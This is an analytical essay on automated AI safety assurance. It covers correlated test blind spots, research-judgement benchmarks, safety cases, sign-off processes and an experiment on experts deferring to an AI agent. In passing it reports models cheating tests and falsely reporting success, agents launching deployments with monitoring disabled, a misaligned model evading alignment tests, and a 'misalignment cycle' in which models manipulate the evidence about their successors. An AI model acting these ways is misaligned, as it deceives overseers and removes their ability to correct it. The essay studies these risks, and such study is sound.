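*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives reasons to doubt AI judgement. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next generation is safe. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

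They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. People may still do a fuzzy task well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they use. The difficulty comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

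Judging safety includes at least two tasks of this kind. One is generalising from substitute tests, such as tests of a model's honesty in staged situations, because a developer can't give a powerful model a real chance to cause a disaster just to see what it does. The developer has to decide how much the substitutes reveal. The other task is combining results that may all depend on the same assumption.

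Training makes the errors harder to find. If people reward an AI system for research they approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but still makes the ones they overlook. AI can also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and future agents may make arguments too unfamiliar for people to follow.

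Many of today's AI errors are easier to catch than a wrong conclusion about how a model will behave in a situation that nobody can safely create. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. A reviewer can discover both by running the code, but no such check exists for the conclusion about future behavior.

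In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, as it did with the aether. Later work comes too late if the mistake leads a company to release a model that causes a catastrophe. This argument is much weaker for milder failures. A company that underestimates how much its model flatters people can learn of the error from its users and correct it.

### Ten tests and a shared blind spot

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous in a certain way. The developer runs ten tests, each of which misses the danger 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume that a safe model always passes. All ten tests find nothing.

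If ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a danger and they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are fully correlated, the chance is still 10%, and the last nine tests add nothing.

Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 1% of dangerous models have some feature that makes all ten tests miss them, such as an ability to recognise when they are being tested. Each test independently misses 9.1% of the other 99%, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%.

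| Relation between the tests | Chance that all ten miss the danger | Chance that the model is dangerous after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| 1% shared blind spot | 1% | 0.25% |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 2.4% |

With a 1% blind spot, the ten tests are only as good as two independent ones, and a hundred tests with the same blind spot would hardly be better. The developer cannot tell from the results which row applies, because all three rows start with the same ten clean tests.

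Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case with ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, an error in that theory could make them all wrong. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every result based on the assumption that it couldn't fails at once. Relying on a few key papers makes the correlations easier to work out, but if an AI system picks the papers, people have to trust its choice.

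Statistical software can find some of the overlap between safety benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Much of the information from the eight benchmarks was therefore redundant. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%.

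This kind of analysis could save people a lot of work, but it can only detect patterns in existing results. It would not reveal an assumption that held for all 192 models but fails for the next one. A developer could also build models known to be dangerous and see whether the tests miss the same ones. If the tests all missed 1% of these models, the developer would need to build about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such miss, and the models would have to resemble the real danger.

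Shared blind spots also affect who should do the final review. Suppose an AI reviewer misses only 5% of dangers but has the same blind spot as the ten tests, perhaps because the same model designed them. The chance that a danger gets past both the tests and the reviewer stays at about 1%. A person who misses 30% of dangers, independently of the tests, would reduce it to 0.3%, and so would add more safety despite missing more dangers overall. That advantage disappears if the person relies on the same theory as the tests or reads only an AI-written summary. A model from another developer might provide some of the same independence and work much faster, though models trained on similar data may share more errors than their makers realise.

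### Agreeing with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how good AI judgement is by asking models to compare proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

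The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced the best research. It includes a pair of proposals only if a researcher scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after the discussion. This rule and a limit on how often the same proposal could appear left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

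Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so Fable 5 scored only slightly above what chance could explain. The other models' results could not be distinguished from chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A model like that might well disagree with human researchers, but the benchmark has so few pairs that a low score could also be due to chance.

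Some of the models' weaknesses look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Fable 5 judged 69% of pairs correctly when the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it judged only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question correctly. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

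Commenters on the post announcing *TASTE* questioned whether it compared models with researchers fairly, since only the researchers had discussed their answers. One of the post's authors replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models had also had too few resources.

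### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models and people by results instead of opinions. It has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and a program scores the final product of each. The model being evaluated only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments and reports back. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

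Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure was

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needs to reach a score / processor time the model needs to reach the same score

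Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide but entirely above 1. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The comparison somewhat favors people, because it uses the best human attempt but the model's average over several runs.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's level, but their final results have improved more slowly.

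In the dispute over *AI 2027*, Steve Newman had expected choosing experiments to be a skill that AI would acquire late. AI had acquired it on these tasks by October 2026. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to check, with short feedback loops, and they warn that this may make AI look better at research than it is.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tried a third approach, using records of its own researchers working with Claude. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in an open-ended investigation, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the tested model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best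 model of November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time, which is good evidence that the Claude judge did not simply favour suggestions from other Claude models.

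The difference between 64% and 20% comes largely from how Anthropic selected the moments. Suppose two people roll identical dice, and someone keeps only the rounds in which the first person rolled a 1 or a 2. The second person will have rolled higher in 75% of those rounds. If someone keeps instead only the rounds in which the first person rolled a 5 or a 6, the figure is about 8%.

To compare models with researchers in general, Anthropic would need to know how often researchers take a wrong turn. If the two win rates applied to all research decisions, over 68% of human choices would have to be of the weaker kind for the model to win more than half the time. Anthropic does not report the real share and says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. Even so, nobody carried out the models'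 suggestions, so the judge knew how the person's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have.

### Why the measurements disagree

| Measurement | What the model decides | What determines the right answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Which research proposal is better | Researchers' preferences | 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers |
| TasteVal | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | The score of the final product | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
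| Next-step test | What to do next in an investigation | A Claude model that knows how the session ended | Won 64% of weak human moments and about 20% of strong ones |

The models did best where they could check their work. In TasteVal, a bad idea leads to a bad score within hours, and the model can try something else. Developers can also create many similar tasks and train models on them. Anthropic's automated researchers could also check their work when their ideas for fixing measurable alignment failures beat human ideas. In TASTE, by contrast, the model chooses once and never learns what would have happened.

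In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide on a political science benchmark. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Feedback may not be the whole explanation, because a model in TasteVal can also spend days on one problem, while a model in TASTE makes a quick choice between two texts. To separate these effects, researchers could show a model two possible experiments from a TasteVal task, ask which would score higher, and then run both. If models predicted well, their low scores on TASTE would probably come from the lack of a checkable answer. If they predicted badly, their success in TasteVal would come more from repeated attempts than from good judgement.

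Safety assurance requires deciding whether a set of clean test results means that a model is safe, and none of the three measurements covers exactly that. TasteVal includes interpreting results, but a program soon shows whether the interpretation was useful. TASTE involves judgments as fuzzy as a safety decision, but they concern research that has not been done yet.

### One more ability, or one without feedback

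Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. People once doubted that AI would learn to explain why a joke is funny, and it did. On this view, the three-month doubling in TasteVal and the improvement in the next-step test are early signs that AI is acquiring judgement too.

The opposing view is that AI learns from feedback, and that judging safety provides too little of it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI learned to write well because people can recognise and reward good writing. The same is true of explaining jokes, since people can usually tell at once whether an explanation is right. But people can't reliably reward good judgements about scheming if their own are systematically wrong.

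The outcome depends on whether skill at easily checked tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. One author, replying to comments on *TASTE*, called this uncertain, but would expect models to be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check benchmark improved performance on the rest. Africa lists five properties that make a task quick to automate: easy checking, a clear specification, fast feedback, plentiful training data and few fields of knowledge to combine. Judging how far to trust a model has almost none of these properties, and Africa expected it to be among the last tasks that AI takes over. But Africa also allowed that judgement might come from general reasoning and search, in which case AI could acquire it suddenly.

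Research that finished after a model's training data ends offers one way to test the two views. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving a model the notes from such a project and measuring how well it continues the work. They also suggest asking models to predict groups of related events, to see whether they allow for correlation. The first view gains support if models trained only on checkable tasks keep improving on these tests, and the second gains support if their scores stay flat while their TasteVal results keep doubling. The TASTE results show no clear upward trend among models released over about a year, but they rest on only 92 pairs.

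Such tests can include only questions that later events have settled, so a model could do well on all of them and still be wrong about a danger that has never occurred.

Developers might instead improve the feedback. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges only the step they disagree on. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts. A safety assessment combines many uncertain results, so the person would also need to know how the uncertainties are related, and existing methods don't handle this well.

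Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would determine the first agent's score. People would have much less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and a mistake shared by all the original studies could carry over into the new ones.

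### People as the standard

Every comparison with expert opinion assumes that the experts are mostly right. In the TASTE study, researchers scoring on their own agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. That figure includes many pairs of similar quality. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and to 83% among those with a gap of at least two points, but this last group contained only 18 of the 58 pairs.

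The 77% agreement on the final benchmark also limits what a model's score can reveal. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and all researchers are right equally often but make their mistakes independently. If a is the chance that a researcher is right, two of them agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77, so a ≈ 0.87

A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers share a mistaken theory, they are right less often than this calculation suggests, and a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them. TASTE can show that a model thinks like today's researchers, but not that it has surpassed them.

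Collecting such labels takes a manageable amount of researchers' time. The scoring and discussion took about 90 hours in total, at two and a half hours for every five questions. A company could reuse the labels for each new AI judge, so the human work per model would be small.

The benchmark left out close calls, but a company making a real safety decision can't. Anthropic faced one when deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold. Experts are least likely to agree on close calls, so their opinions on them are least useful for training or testing an AI judge.

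It is also unclear how much adding human time would help. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or not known about earlier work. More careful reading or a second reviewer could fix most of these. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and would need new evidence to settle the matter. In another 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently. More or faster reviewers would not remove that kind of disagreement, so someone with authority has to decide.

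## Safety cases: drafting, review and sign-off

The person who settles such disagreements usually works from a written argument, which may be a safety case or, at Anthropic, a risk report. AI can already write and criticise much of such a document, leaving people with little to do but approve it. Their signature adds little safety unless they have formed their own judgement, even though signing seems to be the quickest human step to keep.

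### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object. Evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common way to draw a safety case, shows claims as rectangles called goals, arguments as parallelograms called strategies, and evidence as circles called solutions. Arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it.

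The table describes an invented example in which a company wants to let an AI agent write and run code in a closed test environment.

| Label | GSN element | Content | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The agent cannot cause serious harm outside the test environment | S1 |
| C1 | Context | Version 3 of the agent, which 20 engineers use for internal software | |
| S1 | Strategy | Consider each route by which the agent could affect the outside world | G2, G3, G4 |
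| G2 | Goal | Programs in the environment can connect to only 12 listed addresses | Sn1 |
| G3 | Goal | None of the 12 addresses forwards messages elsewhere | Sn2 |
| G4 | Goal | Engineers review the agent's code before running it anywhere else | Nothing yet |
| Sn1 | Solution | A machine-checked proof about the network software | |
| Sn2 | Solution | An engineer's inspection of the 12 addresses on March 3 | |

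In a GSN diagram, a hollow diamond under G4 would mark it as undeveloped, so a reader could see at once that the case is unfinished.

GSN also has symbols for objections, known as defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent posted a message on a public website. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if somebody replaced the software at one of the 12 addresses on March 10, G3 might still be true, but the inspection on March 3 would no longer show it.

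Software can easily find the missing support for G4 and the outdated inspection. Telling whether S1 covers every route is much harder. For example, the agent might persuade an engineer to carry a message out, and no goal in the table rules that out.

### What language models can review

Real safety cases are much longer. *LLMs as Judges* mentions one for an air traffic control system that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 supporting documents. At an assumed three minutes per page and half an hour per document, one person would need 225 hours to read everything, or between five and six working weeks. Engineers call the search for an argument in such a document "industrial archaeology", and it can tire reviewers so much that they comment mainly on presentation.

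The study, from November 2025, tested whether language models could take over some of this work. It used four criteria from the GSN standard, which come in order of increasing difficulty:

- Argument comprehension asks whether a reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence.
- Well-formedness covers structural faults, such as circular arguments and unsupported claims.
- Expressive sufficiency asks whether the case is complete and clear enough to understand.
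- Argument criticism and defeat asks whether the premises, taken together, justify the conclusion.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published cases from the car industry, medicine and computing. The experiment used three styles of instruction and five repetitions, and produced 960 reviews. One researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best when given step-by-step instructions and an example of a human review.

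| Criterion | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Well-formedness | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Expressive sufficiency | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Argument criticism and defeat | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

The reviews gave good explanations on every criterion, but they were clearly useful only on structure. All four models also reported faults that didn't exist or missed real ones. For example, two different goals in the safety case for a drug infusion pump were labelled G3. Only one lacked support, but Gemini reported both as unsupported. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in the same document.

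The study's conclusion that people are still needed was reasonable for those models, all of which are now far behind the best ones. It also rests on one person's ratings, because there was no agreed list of the faults in the four cases. Nobody gave human reviewers the same task, so the study can't show how many faults people would have missed. Some of the low scores for expressive sufficiency came from missing documents rather than a lack of ability, because the models criticised the cases for referring to supporting files that the models had not received.

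The models also scored the quality of the safety cases themselves, and on most criteria they agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. This result may last longer than the others. A company that asked several such models for a verdict would get differing opinions, with no obvious way to choose between them.

### Drafting and updating

Writing a large safety case by hand can take several months. Researchers have automated parts of this since 2024, when Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-4 generate safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* reports that in 2025 Odu and colleagues gave models formal rules for filling in standard argument patterns, and turned the method into an online tool called SmartGSN. Fujiwara and colleagues used GPT models to draft cases about threats to AI systems, along with measures against them. But Graydon and Lehman reviewed such work in 2025 and concluded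 that it was too early to say whether language models could generate safety cases.

Suppose drafting the air traffic control case took 13 weeks and reading it took another 5.6. If AI wrote it instantly, the whole job would be 3.3 times faster, and reading would take up all the remaining time. An AI-written case might also be longer, since AI can write extra pages with almost no effort.

Automating updates could save more, because AI systems change so often. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company building on somebody else's model may not control when that model changes. They propose three connected tools. A builder tool would add new test results and risk assessments to the safety case after every change. A validator tool would help regulators or accredited reviewers check that the case is complete and its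 evidence genuine, and a registry would store the approved versions.

If a change affected 5% of the air traffic control case, reading only that part would take about 11 hours instead of 225. But somebody has to know that the other 95% still holds. In the invented example, replacing the agent with version 4 would not affect the proof about the network, but the replacement could still undermine G4 if engineers trusted the better model more and reviewed its code less. A tool that updated only the test results would miss this.

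Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that developers write only after finishing a model. They warn of "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that people produce to justify a decision they have already made. AI drafting makes such documents very easy to produce. It could also help developers keep a record from the first design decision onwards, but this improves safety only if they let the safety argument change what they build.

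### Who signs at Anthropic and OpenAI

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, describes how a risk report gets from draft to approval.

| Who | What they receive | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal experts | Test results and other evidence | Assess the risks and write the report | One report every 3 to 6 months |
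| Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The draft | Look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence | None stated |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report and the feedback on it | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans can go ahead | None stated |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The decision, the report and the internal feedback | Oversee; in one case, approve | "Promptly" after approval |

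The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board must both give explicit approval when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review.

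OpenAI divides the work similarly. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns.

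Anthropic's reporting timetable can delay assurance however fast the signers read. Risk reports are published periodically, not with each new model. Each covers the models in use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and the next may appear six months after the last. A model that enters use just after the chosen date could therefore go about seven months without a full report. The policy shortens this gap for the most worrying models by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. For some internal models that first appear between reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to use them and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

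### Hours and accountability

Neither company publishes how long its signers take. Suppose a 200-page risk report takes ten hours to read. Even if a company wrote one for every model and released a model every three weeks, each signer would spend about 170 hours a year reading, just over four working weeks. That is a lot for a chief executive but not for an officer whose main job is safety. In the 100-day example with fast testing, removing ten hours of reading would shorten the 36.3-day pipeline by about 3%.

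Accountability is therefore a better explanation than the hours involved for why humans still do the sign-off. A board can dismiss an executive who approves a bad report, and colleagues can demand an explanation. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, so many people could ask for one. A language model has no job or reputation to lose, and that won't change as models get better at judging risk.

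But a person can be accountable for a decision they have hardly examined. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A manager who knows less than an adviser will often approve whatever the adviser proposes, so the adviser has the real authority.

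In their model, both people may try to find the best option. Let E be the chance that the manager succeeds and e the chance that the adviser does. B is the value to the manager of their own best option, and α is the share of that value they can expect from the option the adviser prefers. The manager's expected benefit is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of the manager's effort

Each unit of increase in E is worth B(1 − eα) to the manager, before accounting for the extra effort. With a mediocre adviser, for whom e is 0.5 and α is 0.8, this is 0.6B. With an excellent adviser, for whom both are 0.95, it is only about 0.1B, so the manager has about one sixth as much reason to study the question.

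The model predicts that even conscientious signers will read less as AI advice improves. This is sensible if they know how closely the AI's aims match their own. But a safety case about misalignment is meant to establish how closely they match, so a signer who relies on an AI-written case because the AI seems trustworthy is assuming what the case is supposed to show.

### Why the last human steps come under pressure

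Pistillo and colleagues argue in their November 2026 report that competition will also erode formal authority. The report is about "Handoff", the transfer of AI research and development to AI agents, which they divide into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. By Amdahl's law, each remaining human step holds a company back more as automation advances.

If the machine work takes almost no time and four human steps take five days each, a company can complete the process 18 times a year. Automating one human step raises this to 24, automating two raises it to 36, and automating three raises it to 73. If an early lead in AI could become permanent, as companies expect, a company that keeps its human steps might never catch up.

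Each step in this example still saves the same five days. The growing benefit comes from the extra rounds, so it matters only if the company can use those rounds. Training a new model takes time and a lot of computing power. If training takes three weeks and the signature takes a day, eliminating the signature speeds up each release by less than 5%. The signers could also start reading before training ends. The pressure to delegate should therefore be much stronger for decisions that people make many times a day, such as approving code or small experiments, than for releasing a model.

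The report's evidence fits this pattern. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

These figures don't support the claim in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions too. When Claude "leads" a task, people still supervise it and approve the output, and Anthropic reports no measured area of research in which Claude works fully autonomously. Later in their report, Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least advanced part of Handoff, with senior people still making the consequential choices. Their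 claim is better read as a forecast. They cite company expectations that the whole process could run without people by 2027 or 2028.

They propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set a reporting standard before then. Companies would disclose which decisions they refuse to delegate. Candidates for the list include:

- starting a costly training run or scaling up experiments
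- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- pausing or continuing development on the basis of a risk assessment
- shutting down agents or training runs

Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not specified which. Under the proposal, a company would also report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans. This requirement addresses a real problem, since OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

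A list protects only formal authority. To measure real authority, Pistillo and colleagues would extend their planted-fault test to sign-off and count how many flawed proposals from AI agents the human signers reject. But important decisions are rare, so the sample would be small. If signers caught eight of ten planted flaws, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Writing a convincing fake safety case would also take a lot of work.

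### The 86% trial

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on the common assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand their work to an AI agent. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports how 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand it or end it.

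Before reaching a recommendation, the analysts made four choices on which competent people could disagree. One, as Turner explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. The others were which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and whether large farms should count for more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a virtual coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

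The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, against 50% expected by chance. Reversing the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. Assuming no analyst deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of these decisions. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

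The final recommendation was the trial's closest equivalent to a sign-off, and the agent's direct influence on it was weaker. The agent's preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices affected the estimate, and the estimate affected the recommendation. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of 3% to 4%, and 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) notes that each choice could move the result by several points. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that an agent could largely determine a decision without influencing the person at the moment of signing.

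The analysts mostly remembered their choices correctly. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A signer's written justification is therefore weak evidence that the signer thought independently.

Both options in this trial were always defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst with no strong view lost little by doing it. The 86% figure therefore doesn't measure how often experts would accept a bad argument, let alone a dangerous model. The participants also worked for only about an hour and faced no consequences if the imaginary farmers lost money, whereas Anthropic's signers receive critical comments from colleagues along with the report. Participants worked either with an agent or alone, so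 a persuasive human colleague might have had just as much influence. The sample was small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

Deference on this scale would weaken human review considerably if it did carry over to safety decisions. In the earlier example of ten tests with a shared blind spot, an independent human reviewer who missed 30% of dangers cut a dangerous model's chance of getting through from 1% to 0.3%. If the reviewer adopted the AI's conclusion 72% of the time, they would miss about 80% of these dangers, and the chance would fall only to 0.8%.

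Some remedies take little effort. The researchers suggest that agents ask for a person's view before giving their own, or present the best arguments on both sides, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). A company could require signers to write down a provisional decision, and what would change it, before they see any AI recommendation. This wouldn't help much if AI had already chosen the tests and written the summary, the steps where the agent in the trial had most of its influence.

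### Delegating the signature

The trial also provides an argument for giving AI more authority. IT之家 reports serious errors in 6% of the analyses people did with the agent and 55% of those they did alone. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. This comparison is unreliable because only 11 people worked alone, and they did so by choice. Still, if AI makes fewer errors and people mostly follow it anyway, requiring a human signature may add delay but little judgement. That delay can be harmful when the decision is about fixing a dangerous fault.

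A person can still be accountable when approval is delegated. An officer could authorise an AI system to approve small updates that passed every check, and answer for the results, as managers do for their staff. Aviation regulators already let manufacturers' employees approve some work on their behalf. The delegate also doesn't have to share all of our aims. People let fund managers invest their savings because contracts, records and the threat of dismissal limit the damage that managers can do by pursuing their own interests.

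Those protections work less well on an AI system that decides whether its own successor is safe. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned model influences the training and testing of its more capable successor, which inherits the misalignment. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. The AI that signs off could be the same model that produced that evidence.

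Whether a decision should need a human signature depends on how often it arises and whether anyone can reverse it. Releasing a model's weights is rare and irreversible, so it warrants a signature more than approving a small experiment, which happens constantly and can be stopped later. Suppose a signature delays work by one day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster. It is worth requiring if the disaster would do more harm than 1,000 days of delay. If the signer defers to AI 72% of the time and so prevents only 28% as many disasters, the threshold rises to about 3,600 days. The harm from a catastrophe could easily exceed either threshold.

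However, the company bears the losses from the delay, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that considered only its own interests might delegate the signature even when doing so would be worse for the public. This incentive is a better argument for Apollo's list than the prediction that every human step will disappear, because it applies even if the signature delays a release by only a day.

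## The outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

The executives who sign off on a model at Anthropic or OpenAI work for the company that wants to release it. METR, a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviews some of the same safety arguments from outside. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and listed the main steps in an appendix, which makes it possible to reconstruct an assurance lag by date.

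The reviewed section was about automated research and development (R&D). A model that could do research without people might dramatically speed up AI progress or other dangerous science. Anthropic argued that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

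### From release to published review

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| March 6 | Anthropic shares non-public evidence and the official review begins | 29 |
| March 25 | METR sends a draft list of disagreements | 19 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| April 14 | METR sends a draft of the review | 7 |
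| April 27 | METR delivers two versions of the review | 13 |
| May 8 | METR publishes both | 11 |

The review took up 63 days of the 92-day lag. This is the lag for an independent judgement, since Anthropic had made its own decision before the release.

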